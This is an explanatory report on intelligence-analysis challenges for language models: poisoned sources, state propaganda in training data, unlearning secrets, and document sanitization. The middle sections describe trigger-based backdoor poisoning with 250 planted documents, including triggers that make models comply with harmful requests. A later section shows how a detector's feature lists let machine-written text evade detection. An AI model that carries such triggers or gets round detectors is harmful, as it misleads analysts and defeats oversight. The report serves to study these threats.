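A model that summarizes its documents faithfully and expresses the right amount of doubt can still mislead an analyst if the documents are wrong. Whoever wrote them may have made a mistake, lied, or written the text for a machine to read. Material is "poisoned" if someone altered or planted it to mislead a model or its user.

Analysts can't avoid the problem by reading only good sources. McKinnon told bidders that the IC relies on news organizations and individual content producers around the world. Some are imperfect and some mislead on purpose, but the IC has to use them when information is sparse.

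### Five different problems

The invented submarine case can go wrong in five ways, which need different remedies:

- An honest but error-prone source tries to tell the truth and sometimes fails. The local newspaper reports that the shipyard is hiring welders for the submarine, when it needs them for a ferry.
- A deceptive source misleads on purpose. The admiral knows that the sea trials have slipped by a year and promises them "soon" anyway.
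- Planted training data is false or slanted text that somebody publishes in the hope that developers will collect it. Thousands of web pages assert that the submarine is already in service, and a model trained on them repeats this even when the analyst supplies no documents.
- A planted document can also reach the model at the time of a question. The analyst asks about the submarine, a search tool retrieves a page that somebody put online last week, and the model builds its answer on that page.
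- A hidden trigger is an alteration to the model itself. The model answers questions about the navy normally unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, and then it leaves out the shipyard.

An analyst can read a newspaper or watch an interview and judge its reliability. A retrieved web page usually comes with a citation, and an agency that distrusts the website can block it, but text absorbed in training has no citation. A hidden trigger phrase is even harder to notice because the model passes every test that doesn't include the phrase. These problems overlap, since a planted page is a deceptive source and planting training data is one way to create a trigger. A model can also hallucinate falsehoods without any bad source.

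In its 2023 draft, IARPA suggested four lines of work under this topic. Teams could judge how reliable a source is, either to protect training data or to evaluate new information, or infer what a source intends, using automated methods that explain their results. They could also measure how far sources corroborate one another, or extract reliable intelligence from incomplete or biased content. These cover the first four problems in the list, while hidden triggers were the subject of TrojAI.

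IARPA now lists only three of the four lines, leaving out corroboration. It gives no reason, but "the quality of sources", which it still lists, could include corroboration.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services graded their sources long before they had computers. The best-known scheme is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

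| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The code grades the source and the information separately because reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones sometimes tell the truth. A trusted officer who passes on an unlikely rumor might get B5, while a known fabricator whose story fits a satellite image might get E2. The worst grades are E and 5. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, as with a website that appeared last week.

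To grade this way, a model would have to identify the original source of a claim, since a newspaper article that only quotes the defense ministry is a ministry report. It would need a record of each source's past claims and whether they proved true, preferably by subject. It would have to judge the content against other evidence, not by the source's name alone. It would also have to answer F or 6 when it doesn't know, although developers have mostly rewarded models for guessing.

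The code's letter E covers both careless and lying sources, although an analyst can learn different things from each. Suppose that state television has promised punctual sea trials for 95% of the ships that were on schedule and 80% of those that were late. A promise is then only 95/80, or about 1.2, times as likely if the ship is on schedule, so the analyst learns almost nothing from it. Suppose the station has also admitted a delay for 10% of the late ships and 1% of the punctual ones. An admission is then ten times as likely if the ship is late, which makes it much stronger evidence.

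The same biased station is therefore nearly useless when it makes a promise but quite informative when it makes an admission, and a single letter grade can't express that difference. A tool that extracts reliable information from biased content has to estimate what the source would have said if a claim were true and if it were false, which requires some idea of the source's intentions.

### Reports that share an origin

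The ratios in that example are likelihood ratios. An analyst combines evidence by multiplying the odds estimated before any reports arrived by the likelihood ratio for each independent report.

Suppose the analyst puts the odds that sea trials will begin this spring at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three news outlets then report that they will. Each outlet carries such a report 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so a single report multiplies the odds by four. If the outlets worked independently, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4, or 16 to 1, which is 94%. If all three copied one news agency story, the analyst has only one piece of evidence, and the odds become 4 × 1/4, or 1 to 1, which is 50%. In Directive 203's terms, the forecast is then a "roughly even chance" instead of "very likely".

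In practice the analyst seldom knows whether the outlets copied, and even a slight suspicion that they did lowers the forecast noticeably. The probability that three independent outlets all carry the report is 0.8³, or 0.512, if it is true, and 0.2³, or 0.008, if it is false. If all three copy one story, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the chance of copying is 10%, the weighted averages are 0.541 and 0.027, so the three reports together multiply the odds by about 20 instead of 64, and the forecast falls from 94% to 83%. If the chance of copying is 50%, it falls to 61%. The effect is large because three independent outlets rarely make the same mistake, so when a shared report is false, copying is the more likely explanation.

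Some propaganda operations are designed to make their claims look corroborated. The Pravda network, unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper, consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites look independent but mostly recycle material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. A tool that measured agreement by counting pages would therefore count one ministry statement many times.

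Checking web addresses isn't enough to find copies of state-controlled news in training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They looked for long runs of shared words and found matches in 3.1 million documents. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news domain, and the addresses of the rest didn't show where the text came from.

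Matching words in this way is a workable test of whether two reports share an origin, at least when the copying is close to literal. It would miss more translated or thoroughly rewritten copies, and an LLM can now translate or rewrite a report easily.

### How models weigh a source

A model with the right grades would still need to use them correctly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or attributed the suggestion to a friend or a dog instead. They ran each question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, to measure how far it moved the model's answers.

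On average, the hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had started out doubtful or fairly confident. The calculation with the three news outlets has the same form. The factor was larger for the professor than for the friend, and almost the same for the friend and the dog.

The models got the size of the factor wrong. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a source picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Its hint should multiply the odds of the answer it picks by 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 57% of the time multiplies them by about four, like each of the outlets above. At 25%, which is no better than guessing, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. If the source is always wrong, the factor is zero and the hint rules the answer out.

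Guo and colleagues told models from the Qwen and Gemma families that the source of a suggested answer had an accuracy of 25%, or even zero. Both models still became substantially more likely to give that answer. They responded correctly to a hint that the answer was *not* X, so they could move away from an answer when told to directly. A suggested answer still had a small influence when it came from an openly malicious actor, and explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced the passage's influence but did not eliminate it.

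These models have only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that a note such as "source graded E" in a prompt may not have the intended effect. A safer design would use the model only to extract who said what, and have ordinary software weigh the claims using the analysts' grades.

Models also learn in training to rate some sources as more credible than others. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images, changed only the name at the top of the page, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. In the model they studied most closely, the log-odds of "yes" ranged from +6.32 (a probability of 99.8%) for the New York Times to −4.59 (1%) for the National Enquirer.

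The model's ranking of eight outlets agreed closely with a professional rating service's (correlation 0.88), although the model rated the Daily Mail too highly. Liao and Cao were more concerned about cases where an outlet's name and an article's content conflicted. They wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same stories and found that the outlet's name influenced the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article. Suspicious articles still received a favorable verdict when they carried a respected name.

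Their question, however, asks about the source, which the Admiralty code grades with a letter for reliability. An analyst grading the New York Times would also give its name more weight than a single article. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an outlet's name strongly affects how models rate the outlet than that it distorts their judgment of individual reports. Liao and Cao cite a study of twelve text-only models by Khan and colleagues that addresses this distortion more directly. It found that preferences for certain sources could outweigh content, persisted when the prompt told the model to ignore them, and were stronger in larger models.

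Impostors can also exploit a model's strong response to names. The Russian operation Doppelgänger created more than 700 fake news sites that imitated the designs of real outlets, according to research described in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026). In Liao and Cao's tests, a logo alone elicited most of the model's view of an outlet, so a model would probably give a fake site with a copied logo some of the trust it gives the real one.

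### How much planted text it takes

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is a great deal.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

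The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

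In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of planted documents also determined whether a trigger made the model switch from English to German. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they added 100 times as much clean data.

This result concerns hidden triggers and doesn't show that 250 web pages could persuade a model that a submarine is in service. A trigger phrase is rare, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the planted documents, whereas every accurate page on the subject would contradict a false claim about a real navy. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, but they did not test whether their triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

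Commentators have sometimes overstated the finding. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "even very large" models, and adds that only a full retraining can repair the damage. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the compromised answers were gibberish that appeared only after a trigger. The experiment with clean text also suggests that retraining from scratch may not always be necessary.

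#### Slant without a trigger

Waight and colleagues came closer to testing whether planted text can change the claims a model produces. They started with Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters whose original training included little Chinese. They trained one version further on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of Chinese web text.

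All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to China's government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy". The 6,400 cannot be compared with Souly and colleagues' 250, because here the slanted text made up all of the extra training rather than being scattered through a far larger amount of clean text.

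This effect can occur without anyone targeting a model, and Waight and colleagues think the influence on commercial models so far has been unintentional. A state that controls its press fills the web with free, well-written text that favors it and removes text that doesn't, and developers collect what is left. In the Chinese collection that Waight and colleagues examined, 1.64% of documents matched state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

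Commercial models have been trained on state-coordinated news too. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of phrases typical of such news, the models completed 3 to 10% of the phrases word for word. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favorable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models prompted in a country's main language were more favorable to its government where the press was less free.

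The difference between languages could have other explanations, since ordinary people writing in Chinese may also be kinder to China than people writing in English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results taken together. The finding is a problem for the IC, which wants models that summarize sources in many languages. An analyst who asks a question in the language of the country under study may get an answer closer to that government's view, and could check for this by asking again in English.

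Which way a model slants is hard to predict from who made it. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) asked four open models about ten Russian wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models shared a base model but had received further training for different language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian. The one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

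#### From the archive to the model

It is much harder to show that a particular propaganda campaign has entered a particular model. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the about two billion items in each monthly release, but it could be a large share of the pages on a subject that few others write about.

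DFRLab then gave a large Llama model the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, possibly because Meta filters its data before training.

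The test could not measure the Pravda network's effect, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's statement that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore a forecast.

Developers can filter such material out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and further filtered Russian text by topic. They believed they were the first to filter state propaganda from training data in this way. Blocking websites would miss most copies of the propaganda if it spreads to other sites as Chinese state news does. Filtering also has a drawback for intelligence work, since an analyst of Russian policy needs a model that recognizes the Kremlin's arguments. Keeping the text and labeling its origin would be better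 for that purpose.

### Do chatbots repeat propaganda?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard had tested 15 claims and collected 450 responses. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of the responses and gave no answer in 18%. Sadeghi and Blachez attributed the result to deliberate planting of the claims, which others have called "LLM grooming".

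Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites appeared as references in 34 responses (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

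Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some responses as repetition even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, so these responses must have been near the boundary between repeating a claim and debunking it. Outsiders can't tell how many there were without the questions and scoring rules.

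The deeper disagreement is about the cause, which Alyukov and colleagues argue is "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources have covered, so a search returns whatever exists. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda sites on all sorts of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 references came from the five questions borrowed from NewsGuard, and the other 20 came from five questions that closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about famous, widely debunked claims produced none.

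This is fairly good evidence against planted *training data*, which ought to affect answers on familiar subjects too. It is much weaker evidence against planted documents that a search tool retrieves, because those would succeed exactly where they have no competition. A Lawfare article describes Russian stories that spread through fringe outlets until they dominate the search results for their own invented details. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Planted material and a lack of good sources can therefore both affect the same answer.

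They also offer some reassurance, though less to analysts than to the public. A chatbot repeats such a claim only if the user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the safeguards fail. Most people seldom ask such questions, but asking them is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job.

Of the 30 responses that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claims, only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". The chatbots treated the site as equal to real news organizations, although an analyst would have graded it E and given it little weight.

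Both audits are from the spring of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. But in July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found mainstream systems, including Google's Gemini, still citing Russian propaganda sourced from an EU-sanctioned outlet.

#### Which sites a search tool trusts

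Audits of known falsehoods can't measure how exposed a system is to new ones. To assess that exposure, Mochizuki and Noguchi examined how hard it would be for an outsider to get text onto the sites that chatbots cite. They call this the "content-injection barrier" and grade it low, medium or high. They collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search on.

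Some systems relied mainly on primary sources, while others often cited sites with low barriers. The difference seemed to come from the searches. When an answer cited few primary sources, the search results had usually contained few. Answers about ruling parties cited low-barrier sites more than answers about the opposition did. The political views and knowledge that the researchers attributed to the user made little difference.

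Mochizuki and Noguchi measured exposure but did not attempt any attacks, so their results don't show how often an attack would succeed. The results do suggest that an agency can reduce the risk by controlling what the search tool returns, without altering the model. However, low-barrier sites, such as a local blog or a witness's social media post, are often the ones an analyst wants when nothing else covers an event.

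### Detecting machine-written text

The Pravda network has used AI tools to produce its articles, according to DFRLab, and a tool that recognizes machine-written text might help expose such operations. Dugan and colleagues built one, the University of Pennsylvania's readable detector, partly with BENGAL funding. Besides the results above, it beat the opaque neural detector on RAID, another large collection of human and machine-written text. When each wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the readable detector caught 84.4% of the machine-written ones and the opaque detector caught 74.9%.

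For each document, the detector can list the features that most affected its verdict, with a short description of each. Many are small habits of style. In a collection of academic peer reviews, one feature, which responded to double colons after bold headings, appeared in 11 reviews written by people and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. The word "thorough" suggested a Llama model. Sentences beginning with "I", and hedges such as "seems", suggested a human author.

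A plausible list of reasons could still be wrong about how the detector works. To test this, the researchers had a second model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the change predicted by the feature's stated importance. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 on the peer reviews and between 0.36 and 0.62 on more varied text, so the explanations for the varied text are informative but far from complete. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues also found that about half the descriptions were too broad.

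Another of their experiments shows that readable reasons can also help machine-written text evade detection. When a model rewrote machine-written documents with a general instruction to sound more human, at most 8.7% of them passed as human. When it received the detector's list of features and revised the text three times, between 60 and 100% passed. Dugan and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the lists are nearly complete. But they have also published the code and the trained models, and a propagandist could use the lists as easily as an analyst.

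An analyst would need to consider how common machine-written text is when interpreting a detector's flag. If a detector catches 89.2% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by about 18. A flagged document then has a 66% chance of being machine-written if one document in ten is, but only a 15% chance if one in a hundred is.

Correctly flagging a text as LLM-generated doesn't show whether it is true. Honest publishers use LLMs to draft and translate, and the Chinese government had people script its articles long before it had LLMs. Undisclosed mass production is a reason to examine a source more closely, so it may affect the letter in the Admiralty code, which rates the source's reliability, but it doesn't help assign the number, which rates the information's credibility.

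The paper's place in the program is uncertain. IARPA and SciFy, a program of the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, each paid for part of the work. Dugan did his share while he was a student researcher at Google DeepMind. The paper does not mention BENGAL outside the acknowledgements or connect the detector with any of the program's three topics. Poisoned sources are the closest match, because knowing how a text was produced can help in judging its source and the source's intent. IARPA has not said which topic Pennsylvania is working on, or whether this detector is among the software it expects to receive.

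## Keeping secrets while sharing information

Even an accurate, well-sourced and properly hedged summary can do harm if it reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it. In its draft technical description, IARPA warned that disclosing sensitive information to unauthorized people threatens national security, but that withholding it from people who need it does too, because agencies then fail to work together or to share critical information in time. IARPA therefore asked for technology that increases the flow of information while keeping unauthorized disclosure unlikely.

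Defense officials have complained about the second danger too. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) described a memo that blamed "dysfunction" on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents and called them "endangering" to the department's mission.

### Why a trained model ignores clearances

US agencies mark classified documents as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To read one, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a work-related reason, called a "need to know". Agencies keep their most sensitive reports in compartments, each with its own list of readers. The system works because each document is a separate object that a guard or a computer can withhold.

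Training removes that separation by mixing information from every compartment into one set of parameters. The model uses those parameters to answer every user, so nobody can block access to just the Top Secret information when a user with a lower clearance logs in. McKinnon told bidders that LLMs do not allow "failproof" sharing across levels of sensitivity.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave an example to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but with a model trained on all the agency's files, that analyst could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the problem a catch-22, since a model "knows too much" if it is given enough information and can't do its job if it isn't. Rick Muller raised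 the same worry in his May 2025 speech. Edwards reported his remark that defeating a model's safeguards "sometimes" takes only "asking them in the right way".

The usual solution is to keep the secrets out of training. The agency stores its documents in separate libraries, and a search tool looks only in those the user may read. The tool passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses those documents to write an answer. Many such systems then erase the exchange. Raymond has an interest in this approach because he now runs a company that prepares documents for these libraries, but it does let the agency keep using its existing access rules.

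Its drawbacks are that the model never learns the specialist knowledge in the files, and that the Iraq analyst's assistant can't detect when a report in the China library explains something in the Iraq library. In 2026 the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models had been allowed to read such data but not to learn from it. If the plan goes ahead, the agencies will need some way to remove information from a trained model.

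### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specified information. The standard definition requires the changed model to behave like one that was never trained on the removed data. The surest way to achieve this is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which is called exact unlearning. This is too expensive for a large model, so researchers use approximate methods, which adjust the existing model's parameters.

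The simplest of these, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to make a text less likely instead of more likely. Used alone, it soon damages everything else in the model, so most methods also train on material that the model should keep. Other methods teach the model to prefer a different answer, or scramble its internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up.

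IARPA asked for methods that could remove information about an individual, or information derived from a sensitive document, without otherwise affecting performance. Privacy is another reason to want such methods, and Fortune (2024) reported concern about "US persons" whose data may be embedded in a model.

The standard definition of unlearning doesn't fully fit IARPA's request, because it concerns the influence of particular data, while a secret is information that a model may be able to infer from other data. Suppose an agency trains a model on its reports about the invented submarine and then finds that one report names an informer in the shipyard. It deletes the report and retrains the model from scratch. This is perfect unlearning by the standard definition, but if five other reports mention a welder with access to the hull, a brother in the navy and a grudge against the manager, the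 retrained model may still be able to identify him. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, which is what the agency needs here.

#### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Researchers divide their test material into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. A popular benchmark called TOFU uses biographies of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all of them and then has to forget some.

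TOFU's main score, forget quality, follows from the definition. For each question about a forgotten author, the software compares the probability the model assigns to the true answer with the probabilities it assigns to false ones. It does the same for a model that was never trained on the author, then uses a statistical test to compare the two sets of results. A high score means that the test detects no significant difference between the models. To measure retained ability, researchers ask about the remaining authors and about general knowledge. They also check whether the model still predicts ordinary text well, because a model damaged enough to produce gibberish would no longer reveal the secret either.

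Ataee and Triantafillou add a third set, for material that is close to the secret but should stay in the model. For the informer, this might be everything else about the shipyard, which the analyst needs. They tested 12 methods on up to four models and measured how much each method changed the influence of the parameters on each kind of text. When they removed hazardous biological and computer-security knowledge from a Llama model, the method that best confined its effects shifted this measure by 7.1% on the target, 6.0% on neighboring subjects and 0.2% on general text. A test that used only general text as its retain set would have missed almost all of the side effects. Three other methods had almost no effect. The measure shows where a method changed the model, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

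#### What the audits found

Several audits from 2026 looked for information that researchers had apparently removed from models. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tested whether models' internal activity still showed which texts belonged to the forget set, the texts the model was meant to forget. They measured in bits how much of this signal the original and changed models shared, and called the shared part residual knowledge. One bit would be enough to tell every time whether a text was in the forget set, since that is a yes-or-no question.

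After gradient ascent, a Llama model kept 0.41 bits, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the data. The best method left 0.08. Forget quality, the usual score, was a poor predictor of how much remained. Two methods both scored 0.73 on a Gemma model, but one left 0.23 bits and the other 0.13. The method that left the least, 0.07 bits, scored only 0.56, so an agency that chose by forget quality would have rejected it.

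A trace of this kind shows that the model once saw a text, but it doesn't prove that anyone can extract the text. Still, models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to known attacks that reverse unlearning. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 and were higher in every comparison than those of a standard privacy test. Goel and colleagues examined only English-language secrets that models had learned in fine-tuning.

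Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tested whether a model that had been made to unlearn a person could still use facts about them. Their multiple-choice questions describe someone without a name and ask which other fact is true of the same person. They used three methods to make a Qwen model unlearn Elon Musk. Afterwards, it still correctly answered 58 to 69% of the questions it had got right before, and his name appeared in its written reasoning about 90% of the time or more. In further tests with other popular figures, the name appeared in over 74% of cases. With obscure people, the name never appeared, yet the model still chose the right fact 60 to 90% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but an auditor who searched the output for forbidden names would have found none.

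A Llama model lost information about Musk more thoroughly, but its accuracy on related people and subjects also fell to about half or less.

The widest audit of unlearning methods is *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It gave models invented personal details, such as a date of birth, and tested twenty published methods with each model working as an agent that reasons in steps and uses a search tool. None demonstrably removed a secret from the parameters. Some left it easy to elicit, and others broke the agent. One method did suppress the secret, cutting the share of questions that exposed it from 68% to 0.3% on a Llama model. It does this by corrupting the input whenever a question concerns the secret, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

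These experiments used small open models, and Yu and colleagues adapted the methods to their own setting, so they don't claim to refute results obtained elsewhere. But the three audits used different techniques and all found that when a model doesn't reveal a secret, this is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. An agency that needs certainty would have to retrain the model without the secret, or never train it on the secret in the first place.

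#### Why IARPA excluded output filters

It would take much less work to leave the secret in the model and check each answer before the user sees it. The draft rules this out without giving a reason: "IARPA is not interested in filtering outputs." The sentence appears under the unlearning subtopic, so IARPA may have meant only that a filter doesn't count as unlearning.

There are good reasons to exclude filters. A filter protects a secret only if every answer passes through it, so anyone who copies the model gets the secret without the filter. The filter also has to recognize the secret in every paraphrase and language, which requires a description of the secret and makes the filter itself sensitive. Filters are also an established technique, and the draft excluded research that would mainly make incremental improvements to existing practice.

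Yu and colleagues found that secrets can also leak through an agent's intermediate steps, which include its reasoning, its requests to tools and the results that the tools return. In one test, the secret was in a database that the agent could search. A filter on the model's reasoning reduced the share of final answers containing the secret from 83% to 46%. When the researchers also counted the intermediate steps, the secret appeared in 86% of cases with or without the filter, because the search results still contained it. This matters if other people or programs can see those steps, for example in a log.

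The same experiment shows that unlearning can't remove a secret from a prompt or a database, because it only changes the model's parameters. When the secret was in one of those places, the model passed standard unlearning tests, but the working Llama agent exposed the secret in 22 to 86% of cases. The remedy in those cases is to control what the search tool may open.

Excluding filters has a drawback. An agency can add a filter to any model in a day and update it when a new secret arises, whereas unlearning takes longer and doesn't yet work reliably. A filter used on top of other protections would still catch careless disclosures. Goel and colleagues ended up adding something similar to a filter. Their software estimates from the model's internal activity whether a question touches on imperfectly forgotten material, and if it does, the model declines to answer. This raised the best method's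 forget quality on a Llama model from 0.72 to 0.83.

### Sanitizing documents

An agency can also remove sensitive information before a document reaches the model or a reader with a lower clearance, which IARPA calls "decoupling." The user describes what is sensitive, such as a report's source or collection method, and the software removes it while keeping the document's meaning.

Deleting names doesn't achieve this. Suppose the informer's report contains this sentence:

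> Marek, a welder on the night shift who attended the safety meeting on 3 May, said that the rear hull section had failed inspection.

Software that deletes only the name "Marek" leaves his shift, his trade and the meeting in the report. If 300 of the yard's 4,000 employees are welders, 60 of those welders work nights, and two of those 60 were at the meeting, the navy's security officers have two suspects. To prevent this, the draft calls for removing "ancillary information" that could let a reader infer the secret. Even the failed inspection may be ancillary information if only a few people knew about it.

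ShadowBench shows how well a model can link facts about a person without the person's name. Maharjan and Liu took facts from Wikipedia, replaced names and gendered pronouns with "the subject", and checked that each description fitted only one person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then matched one fact about a well-known person with another in 88 to 99% of cases, depending on the field, and in 62 to 81% for obscure people. It did better when it had the names, so removing them gives some protection. Unlike the people in this test, an informer has no Wikipedia article, but a hostile security service has staff lists and meeting records that it could give to a model.

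A careful editor might reduce Marek's sentence to this:

> The submarine's hull has had problems that may delay sea trials.

This protects him much better, but it also removes the description of the source that Directive 206 requires. An analyst can't tell whether the source was a welder who saw the hull or a neighbor who heard a rumor. A partial solution is to write "a source with direct access", which helps the analyst judge reliability and fits many more people.

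IARPA wants the software to remove sensitive information "verifiably". A list of deletions wouldn't be enough, because a reader might still work out the secret from the remaining text. A better test would compare what a well-informed reader believes before and after reading the report. If the navy already assumes that one of its 4,000 workers is an informer, Marek has a 0.025% chance of being that person. The sanitized report should keep the navy's estimate near that level. If the estimate rises to 50%, the software has failed, even though Marek's name is gone.

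The result depends on what the tester assumes the reader already knows. A report that is safe today may expose Marek next year if somebody leaks the attendance list. "Verifiably removed" can therefore only mean that a specified reader with specified background knowledge can't recover the secret. A second test would have to check that the meaning survived, perhaps by asking analysts the same questions about both versions and comparing their answers.

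### Aggregation

The sentence about Marek shows how several details in one document can reveal a secret. The details can also come from separate documents or questions. Aggregation means combining individually harmless facts until they reveal a sensitive one. McKinnon warned bidders about this risk.

The odds calculation used earlier for news reports shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a secret drone unit is based at one of a hundred airfields, and a foreign agent with access to an assistant wants to know whether it is at one in particular. The starting probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The agent asks whether the airfield has a new fuel contract, whether it is hiring night-shift technicians, whether a nearby road has closed and whether the local hotel is fully booked. The assistant answers yes each time, and each yes is five times as likely if the unit is there as if it is not.

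| Answers received | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

No single answer reveals much, and a reviewer who checked each one separately would approve all four. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent apart from their connection with the unit. If an air show could explain all of them, they would be much weaker evidence.

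A system could keep a running total for each secret and stop answering at, say, 10%. In this example it would refuse the second question, so an honest user couldn't find out about hotel rooms. The agency would also have to estimate in advance how strongly every ordinary fact points to every secret.

Refusals can also reveal the secret. Suppose the system answers three questions and refuses the fourth. If it refuses that question 90% of the time when the unit is there and 10% of the time when it isn't, the refusal multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 92%. The agent learns more from the refusal than from an answer. To avoid this, the system would have to refuse the same questions about all hundred airfields.

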